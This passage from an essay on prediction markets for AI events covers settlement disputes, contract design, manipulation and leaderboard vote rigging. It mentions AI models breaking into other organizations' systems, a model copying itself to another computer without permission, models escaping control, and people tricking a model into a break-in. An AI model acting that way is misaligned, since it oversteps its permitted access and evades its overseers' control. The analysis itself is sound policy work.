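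Forecasting questions show a similar pattern. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old, for probabilities on 568 settled Metaculus questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier work on people. But Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who knew the exact odds would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, because they would always miss by the same amount. The 0.77 therefore shows that the models agreed, but not how much of their agreement was mistaken. All three models also leaned toward "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of a shared mistake.

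Better models may not solve the problem of AI traders acting alike. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that the strongest off-the-shelf models made very similar forecasts in a 2025 Metaculus tournament, while Grok 4 and a model with extra training differed more. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) tested seven models in 64 invented financial situations and found that more capable models traded more alike in ways that the asset's value did not explain.

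Adding more AI forecasters can make a team's forecasts worse. In the spring of 2026, Metaculus found that teams of two to ten of the best systems did about equally well, and that larger teams did worse. In the summer, Wilson reports, a team of all 274 systems lost to the professionals by 12 points a question, while the best ten nearly matched them. Weak forecasters cause much of this, because a median gives every forecast equal weight. A market would gradually take money from weak forecasters, but it could not correct a mistake that the strong ones shared.

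One such mistake is easy to foresee on questions about AI. The 65 systems that Metaculus itself ran in the spring all had the same instructions, which included the line "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". That is sound advice about most elections and wars, but superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress by expecting slow change, and a market full of systems with these instructions could repeat the error. Begin and colleagues suggest that exchanges estimate how many independent forecasters their traders are equivalent to, and consider making traders disclose which model they use. Otherwise, people might not realise that forty traders on a contract about AI in 2028 amount to little more than one opinion.

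## Questions that are hard to settle

Someone has to decide whether the event a contract describes has happened. This is usually easy. Shepstone's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* estimates that about 98.5% of Polymarket's contracts settle without a vote. Contracts on AI safety would be harder to settle, because they depend on words such as "serious" and on events that a company may not admit for months.

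### From written rules to a ruling

The exchange writes a contract's rules before trading opens. The rules set a deadline, name a source for the answer and cover some borderline cases, and they take precedence over the contract's title. The named source can be wrong. Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* describes a Polymarket contract on whether DOGE, the American cost-cutting office linked to Elon Musk, would cancel $3 billion of diversity contracts before March. The named source was a tracking website, which showed more than $3 billion, but according to Protos the total rested on DOGE's false claims. A contract on AI break-ins that relied only on a developer's own safety report would have the same weakness.

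Once a Polymarket contract's deadline has passed or the answer seems clear, anyone can propose a result by putting up a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects within two hours, the contract settles, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. To object, a trader puts up the same amount, which starts a new round of proposals. A second objection sends the question to the holders of UMA, a cryptocurrency token, who debate for a day or two and then vote over about two more days. On Polymarket's separate American exchange, its own staff decide.

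The bond discourages small traders from objecting. Suppose a trader would collect $500 if she overturned a wrong result and lose her $750 bond if she failed. Ignoring any reward for a successful objection, she would expect to profit only if her chance of winning were above 750/1,250, or 60%. If she stood to collect only $100, her chance would have to be above about 88%.

UMA holders vote in proportion to their tokens and can lose some of those tokens if they vote against the majority. The designers assumed that voters who could not see each other's votes would tell the truth because they expected others to do so. But a voter who thinks the event happened does better by voting No if they expect most of the votes to go to No. Some voters also have a financial stake in the result. Galaxy (2026), a cryptocurrency firm, cites a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found such a voter in roughly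 one dispute in five, and found that in most disputed markets the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes.

Kalshi's employees decide the results of its contracts, usually within hours. The contract terms that Kalshi files with the CFTC list the sources employees must use, such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics for employment. Traders can ask the staff to settle a contract, but they cannot force a vote. A committee of the board can rule on ambiguous cases, and the exchange can settle at the last traded price if it considers the outcome impossible to determine. Traders have no independent appeal. In January 2026 Kalshi wrongly graded several contracts on American football results, and it did not pay the traders who had been right until a journalist drew attention to the mistake.

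Kalshi and Polymarket can settle the same question differently. In February 2026 both had contracts on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform in the Super Bowl halftime show. She danced on stage and seemed to mouth the words. Kalshi found the outcome ambiguous and paid 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No, while Polymarket paid $1 for Yes. Anyone comparing the two exchanges' prices for an AI event should compare their rules first.

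### The Strategy dispute

The company Strategy owned about $65 billion of bitcoin in May 2026, and its founder, Michael Saylor, had promised never to sell. Polymarket had contracts on whether it would sell any by various dates. Under the rules, the 31 May contract paid $1 if Strategy sold any bitcoin by 11:59 that night. The main sources for settling it were the company's own information and the public record of bitcoin transactions, with credible news reports as a backup.

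On 1 June Strategy disclosed in a filing that it had sold 32 bitcoin, for about $2.5 million, between 26 and 31 May. The price of Yes on Polymarket jumped from 10 cents to about 80. One trader bought around 700,000 contracts at about 76 cents each, expecting an easy profit of about $168,000. At 1 p.m. Polymarket added a note to the contract: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." Within seconds the price of Yes fell below a cent, leaving him with almost worthless contracts that had cost about $532,000.

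Someone proposed No as the result, and traders objected. Galaxy places this first proposal after the note, while Protos places it before traders had noticed the filing. A second proposal of No also drew an objection, so the question went to the UMA holders. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that voters with 98.6% of the voting power chose No on 3 June. The contracts for 30 June and 31 December paid Yes without dispute.

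Traders who wanted Yes pointed out that under the rules, the date of Strategy's sale mattered, not the date of its announcement, and that the company's own filing gave the dates. Galaxy agreed and called the note a retroactive change to the rules. Galaxy held Yes contracts itself, but the original wording supports its reading. The other side reasonably argued that if a contract can settle on evidence that appears at any later date, it can never safely pay No, because a sale might still come to light years afterwards. Polymarket should have said in the rules how long it would wait for evidence.

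The lopsided vote is weak evidence of which argument the voters found better. Polymarket's documentation tells voters to consider its notes, and Galaxy says they have never overturned one. Before the result came out, a trader who reported losing $500,000 complained that the voters had no choice but to approve it.

Safety incidents often take much longer to become public than the sale did. Google, for example, did not admit Gemini's May break-ins until September. Under the Strategy ruling, a contract on whether Gemini would break into another company's systems by 30 June would have paid out on No. A Google engineer who knew about the break-ins and bought Yes in June would have lost her money.

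A contract can avoid this by setting one deadline for the event and a later one for the evidence. The table assumes that break-ins are equally likely throughout 2027 and that companies eventually disclose all of them, after delays that average four months and follow an exponential distribution (most are short and a few are very long).

| Exchange accepts evidence until | Share of 2027 break-ins that count |
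|---|---|
| 31 December 2027 | 68% |
| 31 March 2028 | 85% |
| 30 June 2028 | 93% |
| 31 December 2028 | 98% |

Extending the disclosure deadline six months past the end of the year captures most of the break-ins that a year-end deadline would miss. Another six months adds only five percentage points and ties up traders' money for longer, which makes the price less accurate. An exchange could instead pay on any disclosure made in 2027, whenever the break-in took place. That contract would settle quickly, but a company could avoid triggering a payout by delaying disclosure until January 2028.

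### Writing a contract on a safety failure

A hospital or regulator might ask, "Will a developer have a serious safety failure in 2027?" In Empiricrafting, the economists Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh, who proposed the sponsored markets on AI and jobs, give four tests for a workable contract. The answer must be verifiable, the source must be stable, the outcome must be hard to game, and people must want to trade.

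Their example of an unverifiable question is whether AI will have caused sales of Cheerios, a breakfast cereal, to double by 2030. Nobody could observe what sales would have been without AI. The safety question fails because people can disagree about what counts as a serious safety failure. Even one vague word can cause a dispute. As Dina reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (2026), traders could not agree whether an interim agreement met the contract's requirement of a "permanent" peace.

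A stable source keeps publishing the same information in the same way until the contract ends. The economists reject any source that depends on one company's voluntary disclosure, which rules out relying on a developer to report its own failures. A contract could also accept statements from the organization that suffered the break-in, court rulings and findings by government agencies.

Employment in a large occupation is thought to be hard to manipulate because even a trader with millions of dollars could not move it. A single safety failure is much easier to arrange. Someone holding Yes contracts on such a failure could trick a model into a minor break-in, and an employee of the developer holding No contracts could help to hide one. The contract should therefore exclude attacks that outsiders direct, and the exchange should keep the developer's staff from trading.

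The last test is whether enough people care about the question to trade on it. Few people trade Kalshi's contract on safety pauses, so a contract on this question would probably need a subsidy even if it named a famous company. The terms below reword the question so that an exchange could settle it, with a separate contract for each developer.

| Term | Wording |
|---|---|
| Event | An AI model run by Developer X reads, copies or changes private data on another organization's computer system without that organization's permission. |
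| What counts | The model does this during Developer X's own training, testing or internal work. Attacks that customers or other outsiders direct do not count. |
| Date of event | 1 January to 31 December 2027 |
| Evidence | A public statement by Developer X or the affected organization, a court ruling, or a published finding by a government agency |
| Deadline for evidence | 30 June 2028. Later evidence does not count, however strong it is. |
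| Settlement | The contract pays $1 as soon as the evidence appears. Otherwise it pays nothing. |
| Disputes | Three experts, whom the exchange names before trading opens, decide by majority and publish their reasons. |
| Excluded traders | Developer X's staff, the experts and their households may not trade. |
| Changes | The exchange may not change or add to these terms once trading has begun. |

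Several of these terms follow suggestions Galaxy made after the Strategy dispute. Galaxy wanted exchanges to finalize the rules when they list a contract, state whether the contract pays based on the event itself or on its confirmation, and keep people who hold contracts from deciding their outcomes.

The rewritten question is much narrower. It doesn't cover models that give fatal medical advice or help someone build a weapon, so those failures would need their own contracts. The price would still depend on whether the developer looks for break-ins and discloses them, so a careless developer's contract could trade below a careful one's.

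### Betting on a catastrophe

Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI causes human extinction before 2031. If that happens, nobody will be alive to collect, so even a trader who is certain of it has no reason to buy. A smaller catastrophe may leave survivors, but the exchange may have closed and money may buy very little. If a dollar would then be worth a fraction *v* of what it is worth now, a trader who puts the chance of the catastrophe at *p* will pay at most roughly *p* × *v* for a contract on it. If she thought it 20% likely and *v* was 0.1, she would pay only about 2 cents. A regulator who read that price as a probability would take her estimate to be 2% instead of 20%.

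A trader who buys Yes in a market on human extinction could not collect if it happened, but might still buy in the hope of selling to someone more frightened. That buyer could not collect either, and would have to find another buyer. Such a market would probably see no trading. If nobody will pay for Yes, anyone who wants No has to put up a whole dollar and can at best get that dollar back.

Two people can get around the problem with a loan. An optimist gives a pessimist $100 today, and the pessimist repays $200 in ten years if civilization survives. At 4% interest, the $100 would otherwise have grown to $148, so the optimist gains on average if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 − 148/200, or 26%. The pessimist gains if it is higher, and has the money while it is still useful. But the optimist has to trust the pessimist to repay. If an exchange held $200 of the pessimist's money as security,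 the pessimist would have $100 less to spend until the loan ended. The loan therefore suits friends better than strangers on an exchange.

Traders can price smaller incidents instead. Suppose they give a 20% chance to an AI incident that costs at least $100 million next year, and a 4% chance to one that costs at least $1 billion. If the chance kept falling fivefold with each tenfold increase in cost, it would be 0.8% at $10 billion and about 0.03% at $1 trillion. Insurers could check the first two figures against claims within a few years, but nobody can check the last one. It would be far too low if the worst disasters had different causes, such as a model that behaved well until it was capable enough to escape control.

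They can also trade on warning signs, such as an outside evaluator reporting that a model has copied itself to another computer without permission. Suppose a regulator puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2%, and believes that the sign would appear first in 80% of the cases where one was coming and in 10% of the others. The overall chance of seeing the sign is then 0.016 + 0.098, or 11.4%. If it appears, the chance of catastrophe rises to 0.016/0.114, or 14%. If it does not, the chance falls to about 0.45%. Should the contract on the sign climb to 30 cents, the regulator's estimate would rise to

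0.30 × 14% + 0.70 × 0.45% ≈ 4.5%

The market supplies only the 30%. The other figures are the regulator's own judgment, and traders cannot correct them.

### Markets on questions with no answer

Some questions never get a checkable answer. For example, nobody can settle a contract on whether delaying a training run made Anthropic's next model safer, because nobody can observe the model it would have trained without the delay. For such cases, Siddarth Srinivasan, Ezra Karger and Yiling Chen designed self-resolving markets, which use a later forecast in place of the outcome.

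Forecasters report in turn, and each can see the earlier reports. After each report, the market has a fixed chance of ending, so nobody knows who will be last. If that chance is 5%, the market collects 20 reports on average. It then scores most of the forecasters against the final forecast, on the theory that the last person has seen all the earlier reports and should know the most.

Suppose the forecast is 50%, Ana moves it to 70%, and the final forecast is 80%. Under Hanson's scoring rule with *b* set to $100, an ordinary market would pay Ana 100 × ln(0.7/0.5), or $33.60, if the answer was yes, and charge her 100 × ln(0.5/0.3), or $51.10, if it was no. The self-resolving market weights these amounts by the final forecast, so she earns 0.8 × 33.60 − 0.2 × 51.10, or about $16.70.

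Ana does best by reporting the average final forecast she expects. If she thinks the later forecasters are honest and better informed, that average is the same as her own belief. She may think the final forecast will end up above or below 70%, but if she expected it to average 80%, she should already believe 80%.

The argument depends on people interpreting each other's reports correctly and on later forecasters adding information. It also shows only that honesty is Ana's best choice if everyone else is honest. If the others all report 50% regardless of what they know, she loses about $8.70 by moving the forecast to 70%. If she expects the last forecaster to repeat a fashionable opinion, she earns the most by reporting that opinion herself. Forty AI systems built on the same model could easily agree on a mistake, and the market would pay them for it.

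In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) try to settle such questions with evidence instead of opinion. Traders can bet, submit evidence or both. The paper's main example is a market on which AI model is better at some task, where each piece of evidence is a test question with its correct answer. A hospital could use one to find out which of two models handles clinical questions better.

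The market uses Hanson's rule but lowers *b* as good evidence comes in, and each reduction pays whoever supplied the evidence. If someone submits questions that lower *b* from $1,000 to $900 while the price is 50 cents, she earns $69 without betting on either model. At a price of 95 cents, she could expect only about $20, because that price already reflects high confidence in the answer. The sponsor's maximum loss does not grow.

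When the market has collected a set number of questions, it scores both models on them and then picks the winner by lottery, with better odds for the higher score. If model A gets a share *a* of the questions right and model B gets a share *b*′, A wins with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*a* − *b*′)/*τ*))

where *τ* controls how random the draw is. Suppose A gets 80 of 100 questions right and B gets 60. A wins 88% of the time if *τ* is 0.1, but only 55% of the time if *τ* is 1.

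The lottery limits what a trader can gain by hiding evidence. A trader who has bet on A might hold back the questions that A gets wrong. If she has 10 of the 100 questions, the researchers' proof shows that hiding them can change A's chance in the lottery by at most 50 percentage points when *τ* is 0.1, and by at most 5 points when *τ* is 1. But a *τ* high enough to make hiding evidence nearly pointless also makes the result close to a coin toss. Hossain and colleagues answer that the sponsor can ignore the lottery and look at the scores directly. That would work well for the hospital, but a reader who saw only the price would learn much less.

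The proof also assumes that traders already have their evidence and do not forge any. In practice they would try to submit wrong or irrelevant questions, so the researchers propose that an AI model check each one. A trader who disagrees can put up money to make the AI reconsider, and loses it if the AI doesn't change its decision. The researchers accept that everything then depends on the AI judge. A hospital would also have to make sure that neither of the companies competing for its contract had built the judge.

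The suggested measure of quality divides the number of models that fail a question by the number that pass. With five models, a question that only one can answer scores 4, and a question that four can answer scores 0.25. This rewards people for finding unusual questions, but the hospital's patients mostly ask common ones. The approach also works only where each piece of evidence clearly supports or contradicts an answer, which is true of test questions but not of most arguments over whether Anthropic's delay was worthwhile.

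### What American law allows

American law lets the CFTC ban an event contract that is against the public interest if it involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, activity illegal under federal or state law, or something similar. Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* quotes the provision. On 4 December 2026 the commission approved a final rule on how it will use this power. Hindustan Times' *US backs prediction markets with new rules on betting* says the rule takes effect 60 days after official publication. Senator Adam Schiff wants Congress to overturn the rule, but the president could veto that.

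The commission proposed the rule in June. Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Proposes New Rules for Events Contracts on Prediction Markets* explains that officials would ask whether a contract is the kind of event contract the law covers, whether it involves a listed activity, and whether it is against the public interest. According to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Public Interest Standard for Prediction-Market Event Contracts*, a contract would involve an activity if its settlement depended on something that happened within it. The commission thought contracts on terrorism, assassination or war were highly likely to fail the public interest test. It defined gaming narrowly, and The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026) reports that the final rule limits gaming to the game itself. Contracts on which company leads Arena should therefore be safe.

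The DEATH BETS Act would take away the commission's discretion over some of these contracts. The Senate passed it on 19 November, and it is the first bill on the industry to pass either chamber, according to Grigera Naón's *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill* (2026). Exchanges under the commission's supervision could no longer list contracts that expressly refer to terrorism, assassination, war, American military operations or similar activities that the commission specifies. They also could not list contracts that people can reasonably expect, at the time of listing, to settle mainly on an individual's death (Project Euthyna, *Senate passes DEATH BETS Act*, 2026). The House must pass the bill before the session ends on 3 January, according to This Week in Gambling's *US Senate Passes DEATH BETS Act*, and it would then need the president's signature.

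The table gives the likely effect on contracts about harm from AI. The last column is based on the assumption that the commission keeps to the approach it proposed in June.

| Contract pays if | DEATH BETS Act, if it becomes law | CFTC's public-interest rule |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system helps terrorists to attack a hospital | Banned | Very likely banned |
| An AI-guided weapon hits the wrong target in an American military operation | Banned | Very likely banned if the operation counts as war |
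| An AI failure kills at least 100 people | Probably banned | Open to review if the failure involves a crime |
| A developer's model breaks into another organization's system | Allowed | Open to review if the break-in is illegal |
| An accidental AI failure causes $1 billion of insured losses | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| A developer withdraws a model for safety reasons | Allowed | Allowed |

The contract on break-ins is the hardest to judge. Hacking is a crime, but lawyers could argue about whether an accidental break-in by a model during a test is illegal. An exchange might try to avoid the question by basing the payout on the developer's announcement, since announcing a break-in is legal. The commission could reply that the announcement matters only because of the break-in.

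The Senate narrowed the bill before passing it. The version that Schiff introduced in March, the U.S. Senate's *DEATH BETS Act* (2026), would also have covered contracts that someone could construe as "correlating closely" to a death. That might have included a contract on failures of AI systems in hospitals. Under the version that passed, an exchange could probably list a contract on the number of faulty systems or the cost of the failures, but not on the number of patients who died.

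Exchanges also set their own limits. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* describes a rule that Kalshi filed in March 2026 after a dispute over a contract on Iran's supreme leader. If the main subject of a contract dies, Kalshi can settle at the last price before the death, so traders who foresaw the death do not collect the full $1. Polymarket's international exchange is outside the commission's supervision and would not be covered by the DEATH BETS Act. Still, The Block's *Senate passes 'Death Bets Act' to ban prediction market contracts* (2026) reports that Polymarket removed a contract on a nuclear detonation earlier in the year after criticism on social media. A sponsor who wants a long-running market on AI disasters would be safer with contracts on money lost or products withdrawn.

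## Manipulating prices and outcomes

Suppose a contract pays $1 if Developer X withdraws its model over a safety fault by 31 December. Someone who wants the model to look safe can buy No to push down the price of Yes. An employee of X who has bet on No can try to delay the withdrawal until January. Anyone who can influence the source that settles the contract may win a bet on it whatever X does. People call all three manipulation, but each causes different harm and needs a different defense.

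### What a false price costs

A manipulator who pushes a price up has to buy contracts for more than they are worth. Take a market run by the automated market maker described earlier, with the liquidity parameter *b* set to $1,000. Suppose the event has a 20% chance and the price is 20 cents. To raise the price to 50 cents, the manipulator buys 1,386 Yes contracts for $470. They will pay 0.2 × 1,386 = $277 on average, so she expects to lose $193. Anyone who knows the chance is 20% can bring the price back by buying 1,386 No contracts for $916. Those pay $1,109 on average, so he expects to gain the $193 that she expects to lose.

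For any true chance *p* and false price *q*, the manipulator's average loss is

*b* × [*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))]

| Manipulator moves the price from 20 cents to | Her average loss |
|---|---|
| 5 cents | $140 |
| 10 cents | $44 |
| 35 cents | $54 |
| 50 cents | $193 |
| 80 cents | $832 |

A false price can be worth far more than this to a developer. Suppose a developer is selling $1 billion of new shares while people trade a contract on whether its next model will lead Arena. If a higher contract price persuades investors to pay 1% more for each share, the developer can raise the same amount by selling about $10 million less in shares. A developer could gain even more by avoiding a rule. In the first section's example, a month's delay cost the developer $40 million and was worthwhile if the chance of a successful attack was above 8%. If a regulator ordered a delay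 whenever the market probability was above 8%, a developer whose true chance of a successful attack was 20% could escape the order by pushing the price down to 5 cents, at an average cost of $140.

A sponsor can't realistically solve this by making the market bigger. For the push from 20 to 50 cents to cost $10 million, *b* would have to be about $52 million, and the sponsor could lose $36 million. Manipulation becomes expensive when other traders keep correcting the price. If someone brings it back once a day, holding it at 50 cents for 30 days costs the manipulator about $5,800. If nobody does, the price stays at 50 cents and she loses only $193.

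Public claims can move a price for less money than trading. In August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, Elon Musk posted repeatedly that his company's Grok was better. Hindustan Times' *Gamblers Now Bet on AI Models Like Racehorses* reports that a contract on Grok rose by more than 500% within hours, then fell nearly all the way back. Musk may have had no interest in the contract. A year later, a 21-year-old invented a polling company and published made-up figures for elections in Los Angeles, Wisconsin and Nevada. Boise State Public Radio's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) reports that several news organizations treated the figures as real. The 21-year-old called it a social experiment and said he had placed no bets. A forged test result for an AI model could deceive people in the same way, and traders who believed it would move the price with their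 own money.

### How long a pushed price lasts

The evidence from political betting is reassuring. On 15 October 2004, one trader's sales on TradeSports, a betting exchange in Dublin, drove the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 in about three minutes. Rhode and Strumpf obtained the trading records for *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (2006) and found that the price returned to normal within minutes. They calculate that the trader would have lost more than a tenth of his stake if he had bought his contracts back at once.

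But the stake was only about $20,000, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported the fall. If the trader wanted publicity, he got it for about a tenth of the $200,000 that a full-page advertisement there would have cost. A manipulated price on an AI contract would need to last only until somebody posted it on social media. Polymarket's figure of 40% for an Anthropic pause reached investors that way in October, though nobody has suggested that anyone manipulated it.

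Nobody outside TradeSports knew what its trader wanted, so Rhode and Strumpf also ran an experiment. During the 2000 presidential campaign, one of them made 11 large trades on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange run by a university. He used a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones share index to choose which side to buy, so the trades contained no information about the election. The trades totaled $3,116, about 2% of all trading. On average, other traders reversed half of the price change within two hours and all of it within twelve. The change lasted about a day when he traded in two linked markets at once, perhaps because those trades looked more like they came from someone with real news.

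Rhode and Strumpf also collected newspaper accusations of manipulation in New York's election betting between 1880 and 1944, when party officials openly bet on their own candidates. Odds usually returned close to their old levels within days. This evidence is weaker because an accusation does not prove that anyone tried to manipulate the odds.

Prices recovered much less in the largest experiment. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, studied 817 markets, many of them about AI, on the play-money site Manifold. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they used single bets to raise the price by five percentage points in a random third of the markets and lower it by five points in another third, and left the rest alone. The gap between the raised and lowered groups was ten points at first, 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. The researchers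 had excluded any market where moving the price by five points would have cost more than 200 units of site currency, about $2.

Busier markets recovered more. The table shows how much of the push other traders had undone after a week.

| Feature of the market | Share undone in markets with it | Share undone in markets without it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone had traded in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
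| The same question was on Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| At least the median number of comments | 31% | 16% |
| At least the median total trading | 31% | 19% |

All five differences are in the same direction, but only the one in the first row is statistically significant at the 5% level. Rasooly and Rozzi could not assign these features at random, so something else about the busy markets may explain their recovery.

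They repeated the experiment with 110 markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars. A four-point push cost $15.72 on average and never more than $175. The gap between the groups shrank, perhaps faster than with play money, but prices in the markets they had pushed up stayed higher every day they measured. They think their results understate the danger, because a real manipulator could trade repeatedly in the same market.

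The Iowa and Manifold results are compatible. Iowa's presidential market had about a thousand active traders, who could check its prices against opinion polls. The average Manifold market in the experiment had 27 traders, and most of the experiment's questions had no Metaculus forecast to compare with the price. A contract on whether an AI company will pause its work for safety reasons looks more like the Manifold markets.

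Rasooly and Rozzi also simulated a market of 11 traders with widely differing beliefs, who undid only about 40% of a push to the price because each was too cautious to bet enough to restore the old one. The traders undid nothing if they took the new price as a better estimate than their own. Most real traders will partly trust the new price. Suppose a trader sees a price jump from 20 to 50 cents. She thinks there is a 60% chance that an insider caused the jump, in which case 50% is right, and a 40% chance that it means nothing, in which case 20% is still right. Her estimate becomes 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20, or 38%, so she would stop selling once the price fell to 38 cents.

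Laboratory experiments have found little harm from manipulators. Rhode and Strumpf report that in a 2006 experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter, manipulators could not reduce the predictive power of prices. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (Oprea, Porter and colleagues, 2008), uninformed people forecast an asset's value using only market prices. In one version, some traders tried to move the price to get the forecasts they preferred, but the forecasts were no less accurate. Laboratory traders are typically students with partial clues about something simple, such as the number of balls in an urn, and they know that other traders have clues too. Traders in a real market on an AI company's safety, however, can't be sure that anyone in the market knows anything about it.

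### Whether manipulators make prices more accurate

*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a market in which one trader wants the price to be at some level for reasons of her own, and the others don't know exactly what level. Her average target has no effect on the price. When the others are less certain about her target, informed traders can earn more from her mistakes, so more people become informed. On average, the price can then be more accurate than it would be without her.

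In the example with *b* at $1,000, the manipulator acts as an extra sponsor who pays $193 to whoever corrects the price. Someone who already knows that the chance is 20% can earn this with little effort. But the engineer in the earlier section needed $2,000 to cover her research, which would take 11 such pushes. A developer that pushed the price every day might attract her within a couple of weeks, but a single push the day before a regulator's meeting would not.

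The busiest AI contracts attract people who look for other traders' mistakes. Hindustan Times describes a day trader who noticed in August 2025 that others were misreading a ranking site in GPT-5's favor. He put $4,500 on Google's Gemini at around 40 cents and sold a few hours later at 87 cents, after other bettors came to agree with him. The newspaper puts his gain at $10,000, but at those prices he would have received about $9,800, a profit of $5,300. Trading in AI contracts totaled about $20 million that month. With that much trading, someone who pushed a price by 30 cents would probably lose their money quickly.

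Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment does not test Hanson's argument directly, because Manifold's users had little reason to expect anyone to push prices at random, but it does show how few people correct prices in a quiet market. There is little reason to think an expert is watching Kalshi's thinly traded contract on safety pauses, waiting to trade against a manipulator.

The argument has another weakness. Traders will spend money preparing for manipulators only if they know manipulators may be present, and readers of the price will presumably know it too. In an experiment by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, managers underused market prices when manipulators were in the market. The mere suspicion of manipulation led to worse policies even when nobody was manipulating. An accusation of manipulation from a developer that disliked a price could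 therefore do as much damage as actual manipulation.

### Changing the event

A bettor who controls an event can win without misleading anyone. Boise State Public Radio lists former congressman George Santos among the traders that exchanges caught in 2026. He had bet that he wouldn't attend the State of the Union address, so he could win by staying away.

Release dates are almost as easy to change. An engineer who holds No contracts on a release by 30 June can try to delay it by reporting one more fault on 29 June, and her colleagues will think she is being careful. A manager who holds Yes contracts could do more harm by releasing the model before the testers have finished. A developer could also satisfy the terms by giving its flagship's name to a minor update. Kalshi's contract on safety pauses is so broad that an executive at any of the four companies it covers could probably settle it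 with one announcement about one project.

Disclosures are even easier to manipulate, because outsiders rarely know when a company learned of an incident. Suppose an employee can delay an announcement by two weeks. She can change the result of a one-year contract only if the company would otherwise have made the announcement in the contract's last two weeks. The chance of that is about 4% if all dates are equally likely. For a one-month contract, the chance is nearly half. Exchanges tend to prefer short contracts because they bring in more trading, but a small delay is more likely to change their results.

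An exchange can reduce the reward for delaying a release by basing the payout on the release date. For example, a contract might pay one cent for each day from 1 June until the release, up to $1. Delaying the release by a day would then earn the engineer one cent per contract instead of a dollar.

### Position limits and surveillance

An exchange can limit how much any one person may hold, but this does little to stop someone from pushing a price in a small market. The Iowa exchange let nobody invest more than $500. In the example above, the manipulator needs only $470 to raise the price from 20 to 50 cents, while a trader needs $916 to bring it back down. With a $500 limit, that trader could lower the price only to about 30 cents, and a second trader would have to bring it back to 20.

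Limits work much better against people who can change the event. Suppose the market gives an 80% chance of a release by 30 June, so a No contract costs 20 cents. In a busy market, an engineer who can delay the release until 1 July could spend $25,000 on No contracts and make $100,000. With a $500 limit, she could make only $2,000. The $25,000 figure is the size at which a position in Kalshi's pause contract draws the exchange's attention.

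A thin market also caps her profit, even without a limit on each trader. With *b* at $1,000, she could make no more than $1,609 however much she staked, because each purchase would raise the price of the next. Few well-paid engineers would risk their jobs for that. So a sponsor who increases *b* to protect the price from manipulators also gives the staff a stronger reason to interfere with the event. The sponsor could combine a large *b* with a low limit on each trader, but this would work only if there were enough independent traders to correct the price between them.

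All limits depend on the exchange knowing who is trading. A manipulator can use her friends' accounts, and on Polymarket's international exchange, which the CFTC's new reporting rule does not cover, she can open any number of anonymous wallets. According to Boise State Public Radio, Kalshi looked up the account of the man who created the fake polls and found no bets on the races he had invented figures for. Polymarket apparently found that he had no account on its American app, which checks users' identities, but was still looking for any activity on the international exchange.

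Surveillance also takes time. TradeSports confirmed that a single investor had caused the 2004 fall, but *The Wall Street Journal* did not report this until a week later. Amanda Fischer of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for financial reform, told the radio station that exchanges catch people after the fact. A regulator who had acted on a false price in the meantime could not easily reverse the decision. Exchanges could help immediately by publishing how many traders were behind a sudden price move, without naming them. Outsiders can learn a good deal from trading records. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, used every trade in Intrade's market on the 2012 presidential winner to work out traders' strategies.

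Exchanges have some reason to police their own markets. Semafor's *The digital casinos need pit bosses* argues that people avoid markets they think are rigged, and that professional trading firms such as Citadel Securities will stay away if they suspect they are trading against insiders. But the column also points out that exchanges want accurate prices, and that insiders help make them accurate. Exchanges therefore have a clearer interest in stopping false prices than in stopping employees from betting on what they know.

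A regulator can guard against brief pushes on the price by using an average. Even if the Bush contract had stayed at 10 for a full hour, the day's average would have fallen by less than two points. Averaging would not help in markets like Manifold's, where the effect of a push was still visible two months later.

### Rigging the leaderboard

Most of the money in AI contracts depends on Arena's leaderboard, where anyone can vote. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), researchers from Google and several universities used a simulation to test whether fake votes could change the ranking. They estimated that roughly a thousand votes could move a leading model up or down if the site had no protection against bots, even though voters don't see the models' names. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) used about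 1.7 million past votes on 129 models and found that a few hundred new votes could change the ranking. It also tested several defenses, and the results suggested that they needed more work.

Rankings are fragile even when nobody cheats. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes work at MIT and IBM Research in which removing two votes out of 57,477 changed which model came first. In both votes, a top model had lost to a much weaker one. A few careless votes can therefore decide the outcome of a contract worth millions of dollars. Two fake votes would not necessarily be enough, because the researchers searched for the votes that mattered most, and a cheat cannot delete other people's votes.

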